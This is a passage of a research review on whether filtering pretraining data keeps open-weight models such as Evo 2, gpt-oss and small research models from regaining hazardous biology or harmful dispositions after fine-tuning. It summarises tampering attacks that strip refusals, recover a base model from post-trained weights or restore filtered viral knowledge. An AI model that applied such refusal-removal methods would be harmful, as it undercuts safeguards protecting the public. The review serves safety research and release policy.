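Another explanation is that fine-tuning usually hides an ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in models small enough to examine internally. They taught a model to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

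When the model had seen few *b* questions in pretraining, it did more or less that. Its answers were wrong on strings without the pattern, and a simple classifier could still read the number of *a*'s from its internal activations. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons brought the old ability back. Jain and colleagues call the added piece a wrapper. If f is the original ability and g the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

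g(f(x))

and an attacker who removes g gets f back. A higher learning rate could change f itself, but people usually fine-tune at low rates so as not to damage the model.

The wrapper account predicts that a model that never had the ability will be harder to attack, because the attacker has no hidden ability to uncover and must supply enough data to teach it. Jain's team tested something close to this with models that write children's stories. Some learned to write plot twists in pretraining and were then fine-tuned to stop, while a control model never saw twists in pretraining. They then trained all the models to write twists.

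The fairest comparison is between the control and two fine-tuned models that also began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control was at 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had also reached 81%, so never having learned to write twists delayed the control but didn't stop it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories, so the exact gaps mean little, but all six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

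How much filtering slows later learning depends on what else the model knows. The control model could already write a coherent story, so a twist was a fairly small addition. Rosati's one-weight example is an extreme case, in which a model with no information about the answer learned it in a single step. A filtered model that knows a lot of ordinary virology may need less fine-tuning than its ignorance of the filtered material suggests.

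The wrapper account suggests that fine-tuning can easily override dispositions learned in pretraining. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in pretraining also learned to answer harmless ones, and an attacker only has to extend that ability to requests the model would otherwise decline. The habit of refusing may still be there, and a few steps of safety training might revive it, but an attacker has no reason to run them. This account fits the tests of SafeLM better than elasticity does. SafeLM's refusals held up well after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which does little to teach a wrapper around them, but much less well after fine-tuning on examples of compliance, which teach that wrapper directly.

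### Precise knowledge and general dispositions

If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for dispositions, an attacker's main obstacle is finding the missing text. A model can't guess the many details of a laboratory procedure from a handful of examples, so someone has to collect them. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which were only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous material. They add that nobody knows how the cost of a truly dangerous dataset relates to how well it would work.

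Their evidence is that their own biology filter resisted fine-tuning far better than the SafeLM group's filter for toxic and harmful text. The contrast supports the hypothesis, but the models also differ in size, training data and tests, which could also explain it. A cleaner experiment would vary how widely a fact appears. Warnings about mixing household cleaners are on bottles, in school lessons and all over the web, so if the hypothesis is right, that knowledge should be hard to filter out even though it is precise.

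### Whether a model has to know harm to refuse it

Maini and colleagues say the model trained only on the safest text failed because it lacked exposure to unsafe text. They compare training a model to raising children, who are taught about violence and injustice in a classroom instead of being shielded from them. They also suggest that later training can remove risks near the surface of a model, but not risks it absorbed early in pretraining.

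The best evidence for learning from bad text comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total, depending on the version, and they trained each version twice.

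Their idea is that a model has more concepts to store than it has separate directions in its activations, so concepts have to share. They measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read more of it should have a cleaner direction for it, and pushing the activations away from that direction should do less damage to everything else.

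The larger models behaved roughly as the idea predicts. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the activations of the model with 25% forum text than from those of the clean model. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of text produced by the clean model and the model with 10% forum text. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of benign and toxic statements, many of them about minority groups.

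| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues call this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. It is a good result for a company that controls its model, although strong steering made the model trained with forum text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. For a base model that anyone can download, the top row is the most relevant, and there the forum text made the model more toxic. Anyone running such a model can also leave out the steering or reverse it.

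Training on better and worse answers does change the weights, and there the forum text gave a real advantage. But Li's team didn't fine-tune the treated models again to see if the advantage lasted. The wrapper account gives some reason to doubt that it would, because this recipe deliberately strengthens the model's grasp of toxicity and relies on later training to suppress toxic output. In another test, an attack that optimises the prompt succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model with strong steering and 38.5% of the time against the model with forum text, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

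The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because recognising a harmful request and fulfilling it are different abilities. From news reports and court cases, a model can learn that poisoning is wrong and how people try to disguise requests for help with it, without reading instructions for doing it. A developer could therefore filter out the instructions and keep the discussion.

### Malware and persuasive abuse

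That division is harder to make when the harmful act uses ordinary skills. Writing malware, for example, takes general programming ability and sometimes precise knowledge of a flaw in a particular piece of software. If O'Brien's hypothesis is right, a filter could keep a model from learning about an obscure flaw that only a few documents describe. It couldn't keep the model from learning to write a program that encrypts or deletes files, because backup and security software does the same things. The model could use that general ability as soon as fine-tuning removed its reluctance.

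The idea that models need to know about harm favors keeping harmful text in the training data. A model that has read a lot of malware might be better at recognizing a malware request disguised as a request for a backup tool, but it would also be better at writing malware. After an attacker has trained it to comply, only its skill at writing malware would matter. For an open release, this is a fairly strong argument for removing working malicious code while keeping text that describes attacks and the damage they do.

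In *Beyond Safe Data*, the fine-tuned model was again willing to write a computer-virus tutorial but couldn't write one that works. The tutorial advised the reader to "write a programming language" and ended with a reminder not to compromise the computer's security. The study's automated judge had instructions to count vague answers and any expression of willingness as compliance, so the resulting attack success rate can't distinguish such a tutorial from a working one. The model was also small and had trained mostly on educational web pages, so its incompetence isn't evidence about the effects of filtering.

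Persuasive abuse is an even harder case. A man might want messages that will convince his girlfriend that her friends despise her. He can supply the personal details himself, and the model can learn the rest from novels, advice columns and ordinary arguments. The skill isn't confined to a small set of documents that could be filtered out. Exposure to abuse could help, because a model has to recognise the pattern to refuse, and such messages need not contain a single offensive word. But this protection is a disposition, and dispositions have so far been weak under harmful fine-tuning.

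None of the pretraining experiments described so far measured how useful models were for tasks like these after adversarial fine-tuning. One useful test would be to fine-tune filtered and unfiltered models to comply, then run the code they write in a sealed environment to see whether it works.

### Harmful answers inferred from safe facts

Even for precise knowledge, filtering might fail because a model can infer a harmful fact from harmless ones. This is hard to study with real text because nobody knows everything the model has read or exactly which statements are dangerous. *Beyond Safe Data* avoids this problem by using MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health effects. The researchers decided at random which drugs cause which effects and which effects are unsafe, then used templates to turn these facts into sentences.

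Statements in this world can run in either direction:

| Direction | Safe effect | Unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to effect | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
| From effect to drug | To lower blood pressure, use drug A | To cause heart failure, use drug B |

Only the statement at the bottom right counts as harmful. The one above it contains the same fact, but doctors and patients need to know about side effects.

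The group pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then trained them to answer ordinary questions and refuse requests for ways to cause harm. One model's pretraining data left out every harmful statement. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, that model still gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the harmful questions. When the group instead forced the answer to begin with a chosen word, without changing the weights, the rate was 30.6%. The model could therefore already infer many of the answers before the further fine-tuning, which mainly weakened its refusals.

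The test counted an answer only if it named a correct drug, so these answers showed more than a willingness to respond. On average, about 13 of the 10,000 drugs cause any given effect on their own, so a random guess would be right roughly once in 750 tries. The model had evidently learned from the safe examples how to reverse a statement and applied this to the side effects.

Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did worse than deleting them, with a rate of 62.0% after fine-tuning. This makes sense because a warning that drug B causes heart failure still links the two. A version with regular safety reflections lowered the rate to 2.2%, but the same method failed on real text once users controlled the fine-tuning.

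Deleting every statement about an unsafe effect, in either direction, brought harmful answers close to zero but also cut general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%. The group says the model had too little data left to answer safe questions well, but the appendix suggests a simpler reason. The general test includes questions about unsafe side effects, which this model had no chance to learn. If these made up a third of the test and the model got them all wrong but still scored 73.5% on the rest, its overall score would have been 49.0%. The actual score was higher, so the deletion may have done no harm beyond removing those facts. Losing them is still serious for anyone who wants a model to warn them about side effects.

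The fine-tuning result is also ambiguous, because the harmless examples are described in one place as questions about which drug causes a safe effect and in another as questions about what a pair of drugs does. The first kind would train the model in the skill that the harmful questions require, so the test would be much less benign.

MedSafetyWorld shows that removing every harmful statement doesn't guarantee a model that can't give harmful answers, and one clear example is enough to establish this. The 43.2% figure doesn't carry over to real models. Each single-drug fact appeared about 1,400 times in different wording, while a dangerous detail in virology might appear in a few papers. The harmful answer was also just one step from a safe fact, but real hazardous work takes many steps, some of which nobody has written down. The group built a version with an intermediate step between drug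 and effect, but found fine-tuning there too unstable to report. However, today's models are far better at inference than one with 135 million parameters, so the toy world could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

The filtered models in the biology experiment didn't recover the missing knowledge after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. This doesn't contradict MedSafetyWorld, because O'Brien's blocklist removed whole documents on threat-related subjects, along with much harmless biology. That is closer to deleting every unsafe effect than to removing only harmful statements. The filter may work largely because it removes so much. If so, a more precise filter that spared the harmless biology would also leave a model more to reason from.

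## Evidence from released open models

Researchers built nearly all of the models discussed so far to test a training method. A few developers have also filtered the data for models meant for other people to use. Two of those models have since gone through serious fine-tuning tests. Evo 2 is a DNA model from a team led by the non-profit Arc Institute, and gpt-oss is a text model from OpenAI. Neither has a matched unfiltered model, so it is often hard to tell what effect the filtering had.

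### The viruses left out of Evo 2

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a base model whose tokens are the letters of DNA. Evo 2 reads part of a genome and assigns a probability to each possible next letter. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters, the larger one on 9.3 trillion letters. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people, out of the training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

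This filter was easier to build than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. A genome sequence normally comes with the name of its organism, so the team could exclude a whole category of genomes without having a classifier judge each document. The team also published Evo 2's training data, code and weights, so anyone can check what the model trained on.

The released model predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When Brixi and colleagues tried to get it to generate viral proteins, the output was effectively random. But all these tests used the model as released, and they warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion.

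### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Two groups tried this in 2025. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. The table gives each version's median perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next letter. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and guessing evenly among DNA's four letters gives 4.

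| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 genomes | 12 held-out genomes |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The large improvement was on the genomes the model had just trained on, so much of it could be memorisation. On the held-out genomes, the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

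Some of the learning did carry over to a virus that none of the versions had trained on. The group scored each version on how well it picked out mutations that help this virus evade immunity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while the other two did no better than chance. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so anyone wanting such predictions would have had little reason to use Evo 2.

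Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can circumvent data exclusion. Their attack restored only a little of the missing capability, but an attacker with more computing power might restore more. Limited computing power forced them to cut the length of DNA the model reads at once from a million letters to 4,096. They didn't test whether the model could write viral sequences.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the result depends heavily on how closely the fine-tuning data matches the target. They fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses, then tested it on the missing species. In both groups tested, less than one GPU-hour of training lowered perplexity to the level for harmless DNA from Evo 2's original training data. When they held out a whole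 genus, the next larger grouping, perplexity fell by about 20% in one case and did not fall significantly in the other, even after far more training.

Evo 2's predictions about mutations also improved, with their correlation to laboratory measurements rising from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 GPU-hours. This was close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. However, ESM-2 is a weak comparison because it does worse on viral proteins than other protein models.

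Wei and colleagues also argue that Evo 2 had some of the knowledge before any fine-tuning. They trained a linear formula to predict the effects of mutations from the released model's internal activations, and it reached a correlation of 0.159. But they trained the formula on thousands of measured mutations in the same proteins, and the same method got about two thirds of that correlation with activations from a Llama model that had no training on DNA sequences. The remaining third is better evidence of knowledge in Evo 2, but it is small. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say that people couldn't readily exploit the model's current abilities for harm.

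*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, reasonably interprets the two studies as evidence that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards, which would make a lack of fine-tuning skill less of an obstacle.

### What a matched model adds

Neither study could measure how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtered and unfiltered text models, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* does the same for models of biological sequences. In the protein study, fine-tuning on the removed proteins undid the filter's effect for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which has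 three billion parameters.

The same team also fine-tuned its largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter was not meant to exclude. This closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33% on a second set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. Benign fine-tuning can therefore restore part of what a filter removed if the permitted data teaches a closely related skill. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, but Wikipedia is much less closely related to specialist virology than non-viral proteins are to viral ones.

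The matched models also show that a filter's effect is easy to misjudge without an unfiltered model for comparison. The two largest filtered models were significantly worse than their unfiltered counterparts at predicting the effects of viral mutations. In smaller models, filtering made no significant difference because the unfiltered models were bad at the task too. Someone who had only a small filtered model might have wrongly attributed its low score to the filter. Evo 2's failure on viral mutations could likewise be partly due to a weakness it would have had without filtering.

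Other filters may be more expensive to undo, because the $80 computing cost leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. The team considers this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. For text, the data is probably the larger obstacle. O'Brien's longest attacks on the filtered text models also cost no more than a couple of hundred dollars each at similar GPU prices, but those models still finished below the unfiltered one.

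### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. Both are reasoning models with full post-training, and OpenAI did not publish their base checkpoints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. The card doesn't include the share of text removed or the filters' error rates.

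In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They then fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with specialist data, strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

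The team first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and answer expert questions, including some about errors in laboratory protocols. This is a much broader attack than training on a collection of papers, since a model that can search doesn't need every fact in its weights. The attack resembles O'Brien's combination of fine-tuning with hazardous text in the prompt.

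The fine-tuned model did well on written questions about biological threats but remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

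Compared with other open models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but on most tests an existing model such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 came near it. Those models had no malicious fine-tuning, and in OpenAI's own tests they had no web search either, so their results probably understate what an attacker could do with them. This strengthens OpenAI's argument that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, but it isn't evidence about whether the filter worked.

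OpenAI also had outside experts review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as most urgent. That is more scrutiny than most fine-tuning tests get. But the conclusion applies to one model from 2025, and open models have improved much since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match earlier scores by the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A developer releasing a model of that strength can't rely on OpenAI's result for gpt-oss.

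### Filtering and ordinary weakness

The closest model to an unfiltered gpt-oss is o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology after they trained both models to stop refusing. The two did about equally well.

They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. If restoring the missing half would add little, though, removing it probably gave little protection, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually survive the loss of half of them. The comparison also depends on the halved datasets, so it doesn't test the weapons filter, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

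OpenAI's model card reports that the larger gpt-oss model answered 16.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the gap to gpt-oss's smaller size, which leaves it with less world knowledge. If gpt-oss had done equally badly on questions about dangerous viruses, an outsider could easily have attributed the low score to the filter instead of the model's size.

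Developers can use a released model's scores before and after fine-tuning to see how capable an attacker could make it, but to tell whether filtering made it less capable, they also need the score of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Suppose a filtered model answers 35% of hazardous questions correctly at release and 50% after fine-tuning. If the unfiltered model would have scored 50% at release, filtering removed 15 points of knowledge and the attack restored it. If the unfiltered model would have scored 36%, filtering did almost nothing, and the attack mostly taught the model things the unfiltered model wouldn't have known either.

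### Getting a base model back

OpenAI released gpt-oss without its base checkpoints, but a rough substitute appeared less than two weeks later. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had turned the smaller model back into something like a base model. He trained a LoRA correction with 0.3% as many parameters as the full model on about 20,000 ordinary web documents, which took four days on eight GPUs. He didn't need harmful text, because he was training the model to continue text again and assumed that most of what it had learned in pretraining was still in the weights.

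The new version stopped reasoning step by step and produced material that the original would refuse to write. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried, so post-training had not erased that memorised text. Some of the post-training also remained, because the model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when the prompt was formatted as a conversation.

Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution (the probabilities it gives to different continuations) "with some error", but he doesn't claim to have recovered the original weights. Outsiders can't measure that error without the real base model, and his tests were short. An exact match hardly matters for misuse, though, because Wallace's team had already removed nearly all refusals from the larger model with another method, and *TamperBench* found that instruction-tuned models were not consistently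 safer than base models after tampering. Withholding a base checkpoint therefore seems to protect very little once the post-trained weights are public.

Ordinary web text can't restore knowledge that a filter kept out of the pretraining data, so a well-filtered model should lack that knowledge whether its developer publishes the base checkpoint, the post-trained one or both.

### What developers publish in 2026

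*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code. Its open-weight examples include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. The open-source group is smaller and includes EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Ai2's Olmo. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data public.

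Base checkpoints are common in both groups. Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba have all published them, and many of the fine-tuning studies depended on them. One of the newest is Prelude 9B, a base model with about nine billion parameters that the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released on 2 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that the release includes earlier checkpoints, training logs and the data for the main training phase. The data for the final phase is still to come, so outsiders can't yet check the whole training set for hazardous text. Ai2 described a series of releases in late November 2026 as fully open.

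O'Brien and colleagues' complaint that developers don't explain their filtering precisely still seems to hold for most prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Without that account, outsiders can't work out what a filter removed. OpenAI's description of the gpt-oss filter is typical in giving the subject and the tool but not the results. Evo 2 and the *Deep Ignorance* models are clear exceptions.

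It is harder to tell how many developers of the leading 2026 model families filter hazardous content from their pretraining data, or fine-tune their models to test the filtering. Mozilla's comparison covers licences, code and data, and none of the definition's ten points concerns safety filtering. Wallace and colleagues noted in 2025 that the reports on recent open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, which measures safety only at release. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is the most thorough developer test among the releases discussed here.

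Developers have a reason to withhold some details, because a full list of removed documents would show an attacker what to train on. But they could publish the share of text removed, the filter's error rates on a labelled sample and the scores after fine-tuning without releasing that list.

Researchers could also use fully open releases to create some of the missing matched pairs of models. They could take an intermediate checkpoint, continue training one copy on the original data and another on a filtered version, then fine-tune both in the same way. This would cost far less than two complete pretraining runs, but it would probably understate the value of filtering from the start, because filtering achieved little when it started late in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

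## Whether the results justify releasing base checkpoints

Suppose a developer has filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and wants to justify publishing the resulting base model. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. The checkpoint lacks the hazardous capability.
2. Restoring the capability costs more than likely attackers can pay, or more than they would spend getting the same help elsewhere.
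3. A model that reads hazardous documents in its prompt adds little to what a person could do with those documents alone.
4. A model that will help with anything does little harm if it lacks hazardous knowledge.
5. The benefits of publishing outweigh the remaining risk.

The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### Whether the capability is missing

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance on the stricter biology test, so they probably lacked most of the facts it covers. But a more capable model might still help with planning and troubleshooting by reasoning from ordinary biology.

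Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open Inkling models, offers a decent reply to this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. The company presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that a strong enough model might re-derive what a filter removed.

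A low score at release is also the wrong basis for judging an open model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should judge the model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it through fine-tuning. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. On this view, nobody can say whether the capability is missing without specifying how much effort an attacker will put into restoring it.

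### What an attack costs

The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and training one of their models took about 15,632 GPU-hours. The attack's share of that is

(2 × 17) / 15,632 = 34 / 15,632 ≈ 0.2%

so the computation for one training run would pay for about 460 attacks. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the attack cost about $100 and the training run about $47,000. Computation is clearly no barrier. The team agrees, and points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more for very little.

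They think the barrier is expert data. Because WMDP cost over $200,000, they infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. If an attacker had to spend $200,000 on data, that would be about 2,000 times the cost of the computation.

That figure probably overstates the cost, because it covers three subjects and includes thousands of test questions that an attacker wouldn't need. The biology papers came from PubMed, so the money paid for choosing and organising public material. A collection also has to be made only once, because copying it is free. WMDP's developers share theirs with registered users, which is reasonable for a harmless proxy, but it means that later users pay little.

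Some evidence suggests that attackers may struggle to get good training data. Fine-tuning on the documents that O'Brien's filter removed was a weaker attack than fine-tuning on the expert-selected papers. Truly hazardous work may also depend on unpublished details.

Models can generate training data too. For their worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues combined public biology datasets, internal OpenAI ones and a set that OpenAI's o3 model helped make. They say that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The o3-assisted data was meant to help gpt-oss find mistakes in laboratory protocols, but gpt-oss still did worse at this than human experts. This was one attempt in 2025, and today's models could probably write better training data.

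Generated data poses a limited threat to filtering, because a model can't supply facts it never learned. Someone with a model that can and will explain the missing biology has little reason to teach it to a filtered model, unless the model they have is monitored or too expensive to run. Generated data is a greater threat to refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a safety-trained model itself wrote the examples for undoing its safety training.

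The data barrier could stop an amateur with a few hundred dollars, but it wouldn't stop a group with the budget that Wallace's team assumed, which included millions of dollars for computing alone. Such a group could also pretrain an unfiltered model like O'Brien's from scratch for less than a quarter of what WMDP cost.

Training from scratch costs far more at the size of today's leading open models, so fine-tuning somebody else's filtered model becomes the cheaper option. Filtering would be most valuable at that size, but the best evidence for it comes from models with only 6.9 billion parameters.

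### Documents in the prompt

Filtered models can still use hazardous abstracts in the prompt. O'Brien et al. reply that a person could read the same abstracts, but this is less convincing once a model can find the documents itself.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improves scores on biological-risk tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped test the fine-tuned model. On average, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The argument for release depends on how much a novice would gain over using a search engine alone, which these scores don't measure.

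A company that hosts its own model might decide that filtering the pretraining data is redundant, because it already needs to stop the model from using dangerous documents it finds online. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers would do this, and it would also block answers that draw on the model's memory. With open weights, filtering is not redundant, because users can switch the classifier off. Filtering would still limit what the model remembers, but it would not stop the model from using dangerous documents it finds online.

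This claim seems the most likely of the five to become false as models improve. A small base model that must be given the right page adds little, but a strong model that someone has trained to research a subject for hours could add a lot, even if it started out knowing nothing about dangerous viruses.

### Harm that needs no special knowledge

A model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the relevant knowledge isn't much use to someone who wants to enhance a virus. But many other harms require only a compliant model with ordinary skill. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its current policy on severe risks, includes large-scale scams and extortion among its catastrophic outcomes, and a biology filter does nothing to prevent these crimes.

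The best-documented misuse of open models involves modified versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Safety-oriented text and labels in pretraining are meant to shape a model's dispositions, but so far they have given little protection against deliberately harmful fine-tuning. A model with bad dispositions can therefore still do harm without hazardous knowledge, though it can do little with biological weapons. A better defence of release is that people can already get harmful help from other open models, so one more base checkpoint changes little.

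### When similar models are already public

That defence is about marginal risk, the difference a release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing open models more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. Thinking Machines relied on the same comparison for Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The compliant versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give.

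The company also says that a release isn't justified just because the model doesn't push the limits of dangerous capability. It considered whether Inkling's image and audio abilities, or how easily people can customise it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

Releasing a filtered base checkpoint is easy to justify if an unfiltered open model of equal ability already exists, because an attacker would use that model instead. But filtering then adds almost nothing to the case for release, since an unfiltered checkpoint would also have added very little risk. Filtering meaningfully reduces the risk of release only when the new model is more capable than every unfiltered open model.

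A single developer can't preserve that difference for long, because it disappears once a competitor releases an unfiltered model of similar strength. But if all the leading open developers filtered their pretraining data, the best unfiltered open model would remain at today's level while filtered models improved. This is a fairly strong argument for a common standard, if filtering works on large models.

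Judging each release only by its marginal risk can also miss a gradual increase. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the risk by 3% over the previous level. The total rise is 34%, yet each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

Meta uses a stricter baseline when deciding which outcomes its framework covers. It counts an outcome as "net new" if people couldn't bring it about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so an outcome isn't excluded just because another company's open model already makes it possible.

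### Base model, instruction-tuned model or both

A developer can publish the base model, the instruction-tuned one or both. The choice affects ordinary users, attackers and researchers differently.

| Published | Ordinary users | A determined attacker | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | Get no refusal training, but a model that follows requests poorly | Has to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools | Can study pretraining and try their own post-training |
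| Instruction-tuned model only | Meet refusals | Removes the refusals and keeps the other skills | Can't easily separate the effects of pretraining and post-training |
| Both | Can choose | Starts from whichever is more useful | Can compare the two |

Refusal training mainly affects people who don't modify the weights, and its effect on them may not last. Tse and colleagues explain that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for anyone to download. Jack Morris's work on gpt-oss suggests that releasing the base checkpoint gives an attacker little extra help once the instruction-tuned weights are public.

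For a strong reasoning model, publishing only the base checkpoint might be safer than publishing only the finished model. Post-training teaches a model to reason at length and use tools, and the attack by Wallace's team built on those skills. The team started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and assumed that the attacker couldn't reproduce its training from scratch. Someone with only the base model would have to do much more of that training. How much more is unclear, because *TamperBench* compared base and post-trained versions of small models only, and open projects such as Olmo publish their post-training data.

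Publishing only the base model would also leave every well-meaning developer to add safety training, and many would do it badly or skip it. If the weights are acceptable after worst-case fine-tuning, publishing both the base and safety-trained versions gives researchers the most access and lets ordinary users start from the safer one. If they aren't acceptable, withholding only the base checkpoint won't fix the problem.

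### The benefits, and what filtering takes away

Research is the clearest benefit of open base models, and much of it is safety research. Tice's team built its ordinary model from an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint, and Rosati's group could challenge that study's conclusions only because the weights were public. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models with different combinations of filters and post-training defences, hoping that others will use them to study what ignorance looks like inside a model and to test unlearning methods. According to Thinking Machines, researchers had to work directly with open weights to learn how shallow refusals are.

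Tse and colleagues list other benefits, such as adapting models to neglected languages and running them on site when private data can't be sent elsewhere. Most of these apply to open weights in general. A base checkpoint matters most to people who want to add a language through more pretraining or do their own post-training.

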